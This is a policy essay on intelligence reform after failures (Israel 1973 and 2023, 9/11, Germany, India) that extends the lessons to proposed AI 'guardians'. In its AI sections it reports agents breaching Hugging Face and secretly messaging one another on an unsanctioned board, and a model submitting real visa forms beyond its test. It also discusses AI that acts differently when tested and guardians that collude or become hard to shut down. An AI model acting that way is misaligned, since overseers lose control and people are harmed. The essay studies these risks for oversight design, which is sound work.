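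Oren (2022), in *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?*, doubts that more voices help much. Israel already had more than one in 1973, when the head of naval intelligence warned the fleet of war. Oren thinks politicians prefer a clear answer. He describes how the next director of military intelligence, afraid of another mistake, gave the defence minister 18 possible explanations of Syrian activity. The 1973 failure was also partly one of missing information, because Prime Minister Golda Meir kept secret diplomatic contacts from her own intelligence chief.

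### October 7, 2023

Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza on October 7, 2023, killing about 1,200 people and abducting about 250. By November 2026 no official commission of inquiry had investigated the attack, so most findings come from agencies that examined themselves.

Roll describes the army's review, published in February 2025. Military intelligence had believed that Hamas was deterred and that its leader, Yahya Sinwar, wanted quiet, so analysts explained away signs of an attack, including some from the last few hours before it. The army had also given intelligence collection in Gaza a low priority, and a warning about this in May 2023 changed little. Shin Bet, the domestic security service, admitted to similar failings.

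The army's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, appointed a panel of experts to check the army's work. The panel reviewed 25 investigations and interviewed about 80 officials, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *بعد 3 سنوات على «7 أكتوبر»... ماذا غيّرت إسرائيل في أجهزتها الاستخبارية؟* (2026). It thought the information available that night could have led to a higher alert if analysts had read it differently.

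Some information reached the people who needed it late or not at all. More than a year before the October 7 attack, Israel's signals intelligence unit obtained a Hamas invasion plan, which it code-named "Jericho Wall". No one told Shlomi Binder, who ran the army's operations division, about the plan. On the night of the attack, he heard of unusual activity in Gaza five hours after intelligence officers first noticed it (Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan*).

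Still, the failure looks mainly like groupthink, and harder to cure than in 1973. Military intelligence no longer had a monopoly, since it shared responsibility for Gaza with Shin Bet. Israel had more assessment bodies than in 1973, but a former military intelligence officer argues in JNS's *I was caught by surprise on Oct. 7* that military intelligence, Shin Bet and the Mossad all misread Hamas's strategy. Roll adds that political leaders shared the belief about Hamas and to a considerable extent originated it, which gave analysts little reason to question it.

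All Israel News reports that the devil's advocate unit had two officers by October 2023, and they could challenge only the research division. The army has since rebuilt it on a larger scale, according to Arutz Sheva's *מהמודיעין ועד הגנת היישובים*. Analysts now pay more attention to what an enemy can do and less to what it seems to want. But the army has also centralised warning in a new operations center that combines intelligence from every front (Ynet's *Three years after Oct. 7, IDF changes as Hamas, Hezbollah endure*). These are internal changes, and nobody outside the army has tested whether they work.

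Some Israeli lawmakers wanted a body outside the intelligence agencies to challenge their assessments. In November 2024 the Knesset gave preliminary approval, by 56 votes to 36, to a bill creating a devil's advocate unit, as The Jewish Press (2024) reported. The unit would have reported to the prime minister and could have demanded information from any agency. By July 2026 the plan had changed, and a committee voted 5 to 4 for a version that would give the job to the existing National Security Council. The council's staff would have direct access to raw intelligence, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *מהפכה במודיעין*. That would address one weakness, since The Jerusalem Post reported that the council almost never looked at raw intelligence and had done nothing to challenge the agencies' view of Hamas. But the council works for the prime minister, so it may be a poor check on mistakes he shares.

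The form of the inquiry into the October 7 attack is unsettled. In July 2026 the governing coalition passed the first reading of a bill for a commission chosen by politicians, 59 to 0, while the opposition boycotted the vote. After Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu lost his majority in an October election, the Knesset voted 65 to 50 on November 25 to advance a bill for a state commission, whose members the judiciary would appoint. That bill still needs three more readings, according to Karmel in *Knesset advances bills to form Oct. 7 state commission of inquiry*. Benson (2026) points out in *Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack* that the army's investigations did not cover decisions by political leaders. The Agranat Commission did examine ministers, but it blamed the generals.

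### What predicts the direction

| Case | Main diagnosis | Who resisted | What changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Missing links | Armed services, State Department | CIA coordinates; others keep their own staffs | CIA had little power over other agencies |
| France, 2008, no single failure | Rivalry and overlap | Nobody with a veto | Two domestic services largely merged | Missed Merah in 2012 |
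| France, Toulouse, 2012 | Missing links inside and around the merged service | Nobody with a veto | Service leaves the police; local intelligence rebuilt | Attacks of 2015; presidential coordination center in 2017 |
| Britain, Bali, 2002 | A misjudged threat | Nobody with a veto | Analysts pooled, agencies separate | London bombings of 2005; center kept |
| Germany, after 2001 and Madrid | Missing links | States | Joint center, no merger | Berlin attack of 2016 |
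| Germany, NSU, 2011 | Missing links, prejudice and misuse of informants | States | Second joint center; stronger federal office | States refused a merger again in 2017 |
| India, Mumbai, 2008 | Missing links and poor response | States | New investigation agency; counterterrorism center blocked | Older coordinating office remains |
| Israel, 1973 | Groupthink | Military intelligence, some ministers | New research units and a devil's advocate | Military still led assessment in 2023 |
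| Israel, 2023 | Groupthink, with some missing links | Unsettled | Larger devil's advocate unit and a unified warning center | Too early to tell |

Reformers' diagnosis of a failure predicts fairly well what changes they want. Those who blamed missing links between agencies usually proposed more sharing or central control, while those who blamed groupthink wanted more independent voices. The American inquiry into the Iraq weapons estimate partly fits, since it called for competing analysis as well as a stronger director. When the charge was abuse of power, as in Germany in 1949 and in the United States after the Church Committee, the response was to draw lines between agencies. The NSU case is the best evidence, because people who disagreed about what had gone wrong also disagreed about the remedy.

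Vetoes do more to explain how far a reform went. Germany's states stopped a merger twice. India's states gave way in the weeks after the Mumbai attacks but held out in 2012, when the shock had faded. Resistance can also stop a division, as it did in Israel, where military intelligence objected. It tends to protect whatever already exists. The absence of a veto does not cause a merger. Britain's government could probably have combined its services but did not.

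A simpler theory is that reformers reverse whatever arrangement was in place when the failure happened. Oren notes that the United States had several separate agencies in 1941 and decided it needed integration, while Israel had one dominant agency in 1973 and decided it needed more. France also fits, since it partly retreated from its merger after Toulouse. But Israel's system was less concentrated in 2023 than in 1973, and its reformers still wanted more challengers, so how reformers diagnose the failure seems to matter as well.

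These cases fall well short of establishing a general rule. There are only nine, from six countries, and they are well known rather than randomly sampled. Failures that led to no reorganisation, such as the attempted bombing of the Detroit flight in 2009, are easy to overlook. The cases are also not independent, because India copied an American model and one man helped write two of Israel's plans. Labelling each diagnosis after learning what the government did invites hindsight bias. Some people may also have reached a diagnosis because they already preferred a remedy, as Yadin's career suggests.

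The table is a poor guide to which reforms worked, because it leaves out the attacks that agencies stopped. Hanan Shai, an Israeli reserve colonel, concludes from October 7 that a country should be able to defeat an attacker even when its intelligence fails, a lesson that does not depend on getting the reforms right. Roll agrees that Israel should rely less on intelligence warnings but thinks it is too early to give up on improving them.

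## Would a failure push divided AI guardians to merge?

AI guardians are still only a proposal, so there is no record of how they fail or how people respond, and any answer has to rely on an analogy with security agencies. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) criticizes lawmakers for treating AI as something familiar, such as a product, a platform or infrastructure, because each comparison hides part of how the technology works. Comparing AI systems to agencies could have the same fault. The analogy is safest for predicting how inquiries, legislators and companies would respond to a failure, because they would behave much as they always have.

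### One guardian or several

In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that humanity might build an "AI nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people and connected to worldwide surveillance. It would stop anyone from creating dangerous technology, including more powerful AI, until people understood the risks better. He wanted to build in limits, including a 200-year deadline for handing over control. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world with one decision-making body at the top, such as a world government or a dominant AI. Such a body could end an arms race because it would have no rivals, but nobody outside it could correct its mistakes.

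Dividing the work is a response to that danger. A disease guardian might read hospital reports and orders for synthetic DNA, and be able to hold up a shipment. If it went wrong, it could delay a lot of research, but it could not shut down a power station. That limit would help whether the cause was a programming mistake, a hacker or an official who wanted to misuse the system.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives a reason to think narrow systems could be capable enough. He describes a future of "Comprehensive AI Services", in which many systems each do a bounded task. Because one of those tasks is developing new services, the whole collection can improve without any single system having broad goals. He also thinks people can use some systems to check others, as long as the systems differ enough to make collusion unlikely. Drexler was writing about advanced AI in general,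 but his argument applies to guardians too. Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors reach a similar preference from constitutional law, and would have people, governments, companies and AI systems check one another's power.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls the choice between one powerful system and many "a real dilemma". A single system would have absolute power over humanity, which would tempt people to abuse it. Several systems would serve people with different values, so they would compete, and he thinks the results would be very hard to predict. His political instincts are somewhat libertarian, but he proposes a design he calls collectivist and intrusive because he doubts anyone could enforce safety rules on competing systems.

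Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, proposes an intermediate arrangement called an "AI Leviathan", in which many AI systems would cooperate, with human help, to stop any one of them from seizing too much power. The idea draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's argument that early humans banded together against anyone who tried to dominate the group. The arrangement works only while no member is stronger than all the others combined, and Hendrycks warns that the members could collude against humans. He still thinks it plausible that a group of AIs with different goals would be less risky than one powerful AI, though he has not tested this judgement.

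### Objections to dividing the guardians

Real threats may not fit the categories. An engineered pandemic could begin with a stolen AI model and a break-in at a laboratory, so three guardians would each hold part of the evidence. No guardian would be responsible for a danger that nobody foresaw when writing the mandates.

Narrow guardians could also undo each other's work. Hendrycks notes that in 2010 the US Department of Agriculture urged Americans to eat more cheese while the Food and Drug Administration urged them to eat less saturated fat. Similarly, a disease guardian would push laboratories to share data quickly, while a guardian against cyberattacks would push the same laboratories to lock down their networks.

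If developers built all the guardians on the same underlying model, the guardians would also be prone to correlated errors. A trick that fooled one would probably fool the rest.

Some guardians could not be very narrow. A guardian that prevented dangerous AI training would have to monitor large computing centers everywhere, including those that ran the other guardians. If it could halt any AI system it judged dangerous, it could also halt the other guardians, and the balance that Hendrycks's Leviathan depends on would be gone.

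The guardians might also merge without anyone ordering it. Hibbard thinks competing systems may calculate that they have to cooperate to protect the people they serve. They might then become one guardian in practice by sharing their models of the world and negotiating a common "utility function", the formula by which a system ranks outcomes.

Hibbard's suggestion was speculative in 2015, but there is now some evidence that AI agents can get around measures meant to keep them apart. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. Those agents came from one developer and were in the same test, so they had more reason to cooperate than guardians with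 different makers and tasks would have.

### Three guardians and one laboratory

Suppose three guardians monitor the same 100,000 laboratories, and a criminal group at one laboratory is using a stolen AI model to design a dangerous virus. The disease guardian notices a slightly odd order for DNA. The cyberattack guardian notices a large transfer of data from a hacked company. The guardian against dangerous AI training notices a burst of computing just below the size that requires a permit.

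The table shows how many innocent laboratories would look as suspicious as the guilty one if a real plot always produced all three signs and each sign also appeared by chance at one in 30 innocent laboratories.

| Signs visible together | Innocent laboratories with those signs | Chance that a flagged laboratory is the guilty one |
|---|---|---|
| One | about 3,333 | 0.03% |
| Two | about 111 | 0.9% |
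| All three | about 4 | 21% |

A guardian with one sign would have to shut down more than 3,000 harmless laboratories to be sure of stopping the right one. So each guardian records its sign and does nothing, which is the correct decision given what it knows. Even two guardians that shared their signs would probably not act. Only someone with all three signs would have a list of laboratories short enough for inspectors to visit in a day or two.

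The arithmetic assumes that innocent laboratories show the three signs independently, but often they would not. A university that opened a center for AI and biology might order unusual DNA, download a lot of data and run large computing jobs in the same month. If one in ten of the innocent laboratories with the first sign also had the other two, the list would contain about 333 innocent laboratories, and the chance that any flagged laboratory was guilty would fall to 0.3 percent. That is ten times the chance given by a single sign, but still a weak reason to shut a laboratory down.

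### What would happen after the outbreak

Now suppose the virus escapes and kills thousands of people. An inquiry would find the evidence more easily than the 9/11 Commission did, because the guardians would have logged and timestamped each sign. The three entries would look damning side by side in its report, and few readers would think about the thousands of similar entries that led nowhere.

The first remedy would be sharing data. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after September 11, and legislators could just as quickly let each guardian read the others' records. That might be enough to catch the next case if somebody had the job of looking for matches, which nobody had in January 2000.

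Someone would have to look for matches, and that job would go to a coordinator, either an office of people or a fourth AI system, which would also rank the joint leads and assign the follow-up. If the organisations running the guardians could ignore the coordinator, it would have the same weakness as Tom Ridge's White House office in 2001. Another failure, or even a near miss, would make it look useless. Somebody would then propose a single system with all the data and all the authority, and supporters could point out that the coordinator already saw everything. They could also draw on the design Goertzel published in 2012, as the reformers of 2002 drew on the older Hart-Rudman proposal.

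The real events of 2001 to 2004 were less orderly. The big merger came early, in 2002, and left out the CIA, the NSA and the FBI, which got only looser rules on sharing and a weak coordinator. So there is good reason to expect shared data and a coordinator after a failure like the one in the example, but much less reason to expect a single system, unless software would merge further than the agencies did.

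### Why software might merge more easily

The main practical reason a failure might push AI guardians to merge is that merging them would take less work than merging agencies. The Department of Homeland Security had to connect hundreds of computer systems and settle the employment rules for its staff. If three guardians ran on the same underlying model, a basic merger might need only new permissions and instructions. Engineers would still have to test the combined system, and some of the data would fall under different laws.

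Fewer people would have a reason to fight a merger of AI guardians. The Pentagon had powerful allies in Congress in 2004, while a guardian might employ a few dozen engineers and have no bases in congressional districts and no committee chair who had built a career on overseeing it.

Speed may matter more than either. The Homeland Security Act came fourteen months after the September 11 attacks. That gave unions, committee chairs and sceptical officials time to argue, and some of them won changes. India's states gave way in the weeks after the Mumbai attacks but resisted three years later. Officials who could merge three AI guardians in a fortnight would be deciding while people were still frightened.

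### Why rivals might refuse

Companies and governments would own the guardians, and some would not want to share. Hibbard points out that even if a single system were better, it might be hard to enforce in a world of competing corporations and nations. Each might build its own, and those barely able to do so might cut corners on ethics.

The guardian against dangerous AI training would be the hardest to merge, because it would need to inspect the most valuable projects of rival companies and armies. Germany's states refused to give up their domestic intelligence offices to their own federal government. China and the United States would have far stronger reasons not to put their guardians under one command.

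A merger therefore seems most likely inside one company or one country. If several countries merged their guardians, the world would have a few broad guardians, each loyal to a different power. That could be the worst arrangement, because the guardians would no longer be narrow but would still be rivals.

The pressure to merge also depends on what the inquiry found. In the example, each guardian held one piece of the information, so people would want to combine the pieces. If all three had trusted the same false data, the better lesson would come from Israel, where investigators asked for more independent assessments after the 1973 war. If the inquiry found that a guardian had spied on lawful politics, it would probably call for tighter limits on all of them.

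### What a merged guardian would neglect

Hibbard describes how an AI system owned by several people could combine their values in a weighted sum, in which the weights add up to 1. A merged guardian would need something similar for its three jobs:

$$u = w_1 u_{\text{disease}} + w_2 u_{\text{cyber}} + w_3 u_{\text{training}}$$

Here each $u$ measures how well the system is preventing one kind of catastrophe, and each $w$ is the importance its designers give to it. Suppose the weights begin at one-third each. After a pandemic, officials might raise the first to 0.8 and leave 0.1 for each of the others, which would cut the weight on cyberattacks by 70 percent. The Coast Guard's fisheries work suffered similarly after 2001. Such a change would at least be easier to spot in a formula than in a department's staffing, provided the system followed the formula.

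### Could anyone split it again?

Officials could shrink the Office of the Director of National Intelligence by sending borrowed staff back to their agencies, but engineers could not split up a merged guardian that way. An AI model stores what it has learned across a very large set of numbers, and no reliable method exists for removing one subject while leaving the rest intact. To get narrow guardians back, developers would probably have to train new ones.

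Software has one advantage here, since engineers could keep copies of the original guardians. The US government had no such option when it broke up the Immigration and Naturalization Service. But a stored guardian would have no information about newer threats, and the people who had run it might have moved on.

The merged system might also be hard to switch off. Hendrycks expects some AI agents to become so entangled in power grids and financial systems that they will be difficult to deactivate. A general guardian would be entangled from the start, because its designers would have connected it to those systems on purpose. Hibbard thinks that societies can correct bad political decisions, but that a bad decision in developing AI is "likely to be impossible to correct".

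### Testing the guardians on old cases

Nobody can rerun the years after September 11 with the old agencies, but AI guardians would be easier to study. Engineers could test them on records of past outbreaks, hacks and false alarms, with the guardians separate, sharing data, or merged, and count the threats each arrangement caught and the false alarms it raised. Governments could run these tests before a failure put them under pressure to act.

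This is the biggest difference between guardians and agencies, though replays have limits:

- There have been few real catastrophes. If the separate guardians caught 10 of 20 replayed cases and the merged one caught 12, the difference could easily be luck.
- The test has to include the noise. A file that investigators compiled after the event contains mostly the clues that turned out to matter, so any system would look good on it.
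- The system may already know the answer. A model trained on public documents has probably read about Khalid al Mihdhar's visa.
- The system may behave differently during a test. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen, which installed software that lowered its cars' emissions only while regulators were measuring them.

A test can also affect the real world. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Between May and August 2026 it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. A guardian in a replay might have the power to close laboratories, so engineers would need to be much surer that it could not reach real ones.

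### How governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 also forced governments to decide who should oversee AI companies. Their choices are a small, recent example of how governments reorganise after AI failures, but every body described here consists of people overseeing AI, and none would run or merge AI guardians.

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) listed the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* noted that the force's job was to coordinate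 and that the administration did not present it as a conventional regulator.

The force adopted its charter on October 15, which began a 120-day period for working out the government's approach. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models. These are close to the subjects of the three hypothetical guardians, and the force chose to study them together. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account.

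The force's first practical task was information sharing. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official on the force, is designing a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches and other incidents. Clayton said the force was considering making such reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). For now, the force relies on an accord that AI companies signed voluntarily in September.

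Existing reporting rules left a gap. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by companies and government evaluators. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation.

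On November 5 the Justice Department created a Super Intelligence Task Force to deal with foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters who might compromise American AI. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the attorney general saying that it would help the department work with Clayton's group. A month after setting up a coordinator, Washington had two bodies with almost the same name. Authority has been concentrated most clearly in Clayton, who leads both the intelligence community and the coordinating group.

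In California, Governor Gavin Newsom released an expert panel's recommendations on November 18, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The recommendations would let state officials order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous AI system if its developer refused to contain it. Companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days. The state would license independent auditors and consider assigning their work, so that auditors would not depend on the companies they examine. These powers are stronger than the federal force's, but legislators would first have to pass them.

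The clearest call for consolidation came from Britain, where on September 14 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights described the law on AI as fragmented and asked for a single, independent oversight body with the power to punish wrongdoing. According to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones, and developers work with the government's AI Security Institute only voluntarily. The committee was mainly concerned with privacy, discrimination and people's ability to challenge automated decisions. It was not responding to a single disaster, so its proposal is weak evidence that failures cause mergers.

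On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced something looser than a merger. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a proposed international agreement called the Manchester Compact. He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that he also saw evidence of AI's role in a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. Like the council that advised President Bush in 2001, the committee leaves each department and regulator in place, but ministers will find it harder to ignore a prime minister than agencies found it to ignore Ridge.

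## How could separate AI guardians share warnings without merging?

Governments have devised several ways for agencies to warn each other without merging. Agencies can let each other search their records, keep a joint index of which agency has a file on which person, or send analysts to a center that has no power to act. They can also put one person in charge of each case. We can roughly test these arrangements against the events of 2000 and 2001, though the test favors them because we now know which names mattered.

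### Searchable records with an audit trail

The best-known design comes from the Markle Foundation's *Creating a Trusted Network for Homeland Security* (2003), the second report of a task force of technologists, former officials and civil liberties advocates. They opposed a central database in Washington, because its copies would go out of date and a single store is vulnerable. They also opposed opening everything to everyone, which would make leaks likelier and bury analysts in noise. Their network would work roughly like this:

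1. Each agency keeps its own records and lists them in a shared directory. The directory gives the subject of a record and its owner, but not its contents.
2. An analyst elsewhere searches the directory for a person, place or method and finds a pointer to the record.
3. The system checks who the analyst is and what that analyst may see. A permission can cover a single purpose and run out after a set time.
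4. The analyst gets the record, or the name of an official who can decide whether to release it.
5. A tamper-resistant log records the search, the answer and everyone who later receives the record.

The network would also run standing searches, comparing new records with watchlists without waiting for an analyst to ask. That was a sensible response to the failure in January 2000, when nobody asked the NSA for Nawaf al Hazmi's surname.

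The 9/11 Commission called this framework "outstanding" and urged the president to build it. One commissioner, Slade Gorton, sat on the Markle task force, so the endorsement was not entirely independent. The Commission also said that report writers should separate facts from the sources and methods behind them, so that the facts can be shared widely. Under that rule, the CIA could have told the FBI that Khalid al Mihdhar had an American visa without revealing who had photocopied his passport.

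The Markle Foundation's first report, in October 2002, described what linked records could have revealed in late August 2001. Hazmi and Mihdhar bought their airline tickets in their real names, which were by then on the TIPOFF watchlist. Address records would have linked Hazmi to his brother Salem, and Mihdhar to Mohamed Atta and Marwan al Shehhi, who flew the planes into the World Trade Center. Majed Moqed had used Mihdhar's frequent-flyer number, and Atta's telephone numbers would have led to five more hijackers. Starting from Hazmi and Mihdhar, these links would have identified eleven of the nineteen hijackers. An immigration list of people with expired visas would have added a twelfth, who could have led to the rest.

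This example makes linking records look effective, but it was partly an advertisement, since it drew on work by a software company that sold such tools. The company already knew the answers when it chose which links to follow. The example doesn't include a count of the innocent passengers who shared an address or telephone number with someone on a list. The method also depended on the watchlist, and neither man was on it before August 24, so a standing search would have found nothing until then.

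Logs have limits too. They helped reviewers find the FBI's improper searches of surveillance data, but only after the searches had happened, and nobody was watching when Chelsea Manning copied the State Department's cables. But logs can also help officials trace errors. During the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, police looked for a white truck that had nothing to do with the killings. The Markle design would have let officials find every analysis that relied on such a mistake and warn its readers. If the agencies had been able to do that with Curveball, the refugee whose invented story was used throughout the Iraq weapons estimate, they might have noticed how many reports relied on one man.

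The government moved slowly. In 2006 the task force called trusted sharing "more of an aspiration than a reality", according to ASIS's *A Plan for Sharing* (2006). FCW's *Markle suggests ways info sharing, security can coexist* (2006) lists what the task force still wanted, including a way to settle disputes between agencies over how much to share.

### An index of who holds a file

Germany built something narrower, a counter-terrorism database that the Federal Criminal Police Office runs for federal and state police, customs investigators and the intelligence services. It listed about 17,000 people in 2013, according to The Washington Times (2013).

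Each entry has two parts. The basic part identifies the person by details such as name, address and photograph. The extended part covers details such as bank accounts, religion, useful skills and known meeting places. An official whose search for a name matches the basic part sees those details and which agency made the entry. For the extended part, the official sees only that a record exists, who holds it and its file number. The holder then decides, under the ordinary law on transferring data, whether to release it. In an emergency, officials can open the extended part directly, but they may use the information only when doing so is essential to avert a present danger from terrorism.

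A citizen challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 April 2013* (2013) upheld its basic structure. The judges considered it an especially serious intrusion for secret services to pass data to the police, because the services watch people long before there is evidence of a crime and the police can act against those people. They accepted the database because it mainly helped one office find out which other office to ask.

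The Federal Constitutional Court rejected several details of the counter-terrorism database law. The most relevant was the "reverse search", in which an official enters characteristics instead of a name. *The general structure of the counter-terrorism database* (2013), the court's official summary, gives the example of a search for people of a certain religion and training who go to a certain meeting place. Under the old law, the official got the names and addresses of everyone who matched. The court ruled that such a search may return only the file number and the name of the agency that holds the file. It also required an audit about every two years and regular public reports on how agencies used the database.

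An index would have helped most in June 2001. "Jane", the FBI analyst who took the Kuala Lumpur photographs to New York, knew Mihdhar's name from NSA reports. If she had searched the index for it, she would have learned that the CIA had a file on him, and she could have asked the CIA analyst in the same meeting about it. The CIA could still have refused her, but nobody could have used the excuse that they didn't know there was anything to ask.

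An index would have done little in January 2000, when the CIA had only Hazmi's first name. It would not have helped the Minneapolis agents either. Ahmed Ressam could recognise Zacarias Moussaoui, but no one had yet asked him, so there was no record for the index to point to.

### A center that can analyse but not act

The joint centers in Britain and Germany work this way, as did the forerunner of America's NCTC. This design is attractive because the people who see the most information have no authority over anyone.

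In January 2000, a center with staff from the CIA, NSA and State Department would probably have found Hazmi's surname and visa within days. But it could only have asked for someone to meet the group at Bangkok airport, and a busy CIA station might have refused. The center would also have needed to give its staff a clear duty to read the information they received, which the FBI staff in the CIA's bin Laden Unit had lacked.

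A center can also get a case wrong after every agency has seen the evidence, as Germany's did with Anis Amri, the Berlin Christmas market attacker. Once the agencies have agreed on an assessment, none of them has much reason to keep investigating.

### A person in charge of the case

The 9/11 Commission wanted someone in charge of each case and kept asking its witnesses, "Who is the quarterback?" It distinguished joint action under that person from ordinary cooperation, in which one agency defines the problem and then asks the others for help.

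Seven of the ten missed opportunities on the Commission's list concern Mihdhar and Hazmi. One diligent manager responsible for the two men could have prevented any of these seven misses, for example by asking the NSA for a surname in January 2000 or by refusing to let the FBI mark the August 2001 search "Routine". None of the other arrangements could have prevented as many. But the manager would have had to keep the case open for twenty months, including long stretches when nothing seemed to be happening, and in 2000 it would have been one case among many.

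A case manager can't handle a thousand cases, so managers need another way to choose which ones to take. An index can produce a short list, and the manager can make sure somebody works through it.

### Applying the options to AI guardians

In the earlier example, three guardians each saw one suspicious sign at thousands of laboratories, only one of which was guilty. Each guardian could send the index a list of laboratory numbers without sharing its DNA orders, network traffic or computing records, and the index could report only the laboratories on all three lists. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection can find the overlap without revealing the rest of any guardian's list.

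The German judgments suggest caution about comparing whole lists, which is closer to data mining than to looking up a name. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Counter-Terrorism Database Act II* (2020) allowed data mining in the shared database only to protect especially important interests, and only when officials could point to a specific group, danger or suspicion. Laboratories have weaker privacy claims than people, but many of the records would be about the people who work there.

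| Arrangement | What passes between guardians | Who can act | What one compromised guardian could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links | Nothing | Each guardian in its own field | Misuse its own powers, with no other guardian placed to notice |
| Searchable records | Records released in reply to logged searches | Each guardian in its own field | Copy whatever its permissions allow, or plant false records that others trust |
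| Index | Laboratory numbers and the name of the record holder | Each guardian in its own field | Learn which laboratories others suspect, flood the index, or hide a laboratory by not listing it |
| Analysis-only center | Records go to the center and assessments come back | Each guardian in its own field | Feed the center false data; a compromised center could mislead all the guardians but could not close a laboratory |
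| Human case manager | Case summaries and assigned tasks | Guardians, on the manager's instructions | Mislead the manager about its own findings, but not give orders to others |
| Full merger | Everything | The single system | Use every power, with no separate guardian to object |

The index exposes the least data, but if it reports only laboratories on all three lists, one compromised guardian can hide a plot by leaving out one number. Reporting laboratories on any two lists would prevent this, but it would flag about 330 innocent laboratories instead of four, if the signs were independent. Human inspectors could check a sample of those.

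Some current work on AI agents separates the power to propose an action from the power to approve it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) describes a design for large companies in which one layer of software proposes an action, another decides, a third issues a permit, and a checkpoint verifies the permit before the action is carried out. Every autonomous action must also be logged and reversible. Under a similar design for guardians, the disease guardian could propose holding a shipment of DNA but could not hold it alone.

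Goujon, an engineer at IBM, reports no measurements, and his preprint has not been peer reviewed. He claims a guarantee only if a working checkpoint covers every route to action, nobody has stolen the keys, and the action carried out is exactly the one approved. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had found a channel their developers never authorized, and a gap like that would break the first condition. The deciding layer also becomes the most valuable target, because whoever controls it can widen what every guardian may do. It would be safer for people to decide, at least on actions that are hard to undo. Destroying virus samples is one such action, whereas officials can still release a shipment that a guardian has delayed.

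### Rules that slow a merger

These arrangements would be of little use if frightened officials could replace them with a single system within two weeks. Legislators could write some obstacles to such a merger into law beforehand. Acting early matters because, as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out, regulators tend to focus on AI systems already in use, when the effects of early design choices are hard to undo.

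One obstacle is an expiry date. Congress set many of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, including the change that removed the wall. In March 2006 it made nearly all of them permanent. The deadline still gave critics some leverage, because the renewal law also ordered audits. Those audits revealed that the FBI had misused national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval.

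Germany's experience with legislative deadlines is also mixed. The Constitutional Court allowed the flawed parts of the database law to continue only until December 31, 2014, and parliament passed its corrections thirteen days before the deadline. In October 2024, the court's *Certain powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office for data collection* (2024) found fault with the office's rules on retaining data. The court gave legislators until July 2025 to act, then extended the deadline to March 2026. Arzt (2025), in a statement for a parliamentary hearing, questioned why the Bundestag should still pass its bill three days after the hearing. An expiry date for a merger should therefore bring back the separate guardians automatically if legislators do nothing, so that delay doesn't prolong the merger.

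Legislators could also demand numbers before a merger. In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration was planning CAPPS II, a system that would score airline passengers for risk, partly by judging whether they were "rooted in the community". Congress blocked it until the GAO had reviewed whether it worked, what it would do to privacy, and whether errors in the data would produce many false alarms. The GAO reported in February 2004 that the agency had satisfied only one of eight conditions, and the government dropped the system that summer.

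That law did not ask what the country would lose by relying on one system. For guardians, engineers could measure the loss on test cases. Suppose, hypothetically, that two guardians that watch for the same threat each catch 60 of 100 staged plots. If they catch 45 of the same ones, together they catch

$$60 + 60 - 45 = 75$$

so a merged guardian has to catch more than 75 before the merger improves detection. If 58 of their catches are the same, together they catch only 62, and there is little redundancy to lose. Officials would need both this figure and the number of false alarms, since a merged system could beat 75 simply by raising the alarm more often.

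A third rule would require separate votes on pooling data and pooling authority. The German database works somewhat like this, because permission to find a record does not include permission to read all of it or act on it. Without such a rule, a small change in settings can give a coordinator that already sees everything the power to act. A separate vote would force someone to defend that change in public.

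Finally, the law could require a tested way to split the system up again. Since 2010, American law has required the largest banks to submit plans for winding themselves down in a crisis. In April 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five big banks, which suggests that outsiders need to check such plans. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act also requires financial firms to test their plans for leaving important technology suppliers. Stored copies of the separate guardians would go out of date, so those guardians would have to keep running and learning beside the merged one. Engineers could switch off the merged system for a day every few months and check whether the others still caught the test cases. This would be expensive because the separate systems could never be retired.

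### Do partial links stay partial?

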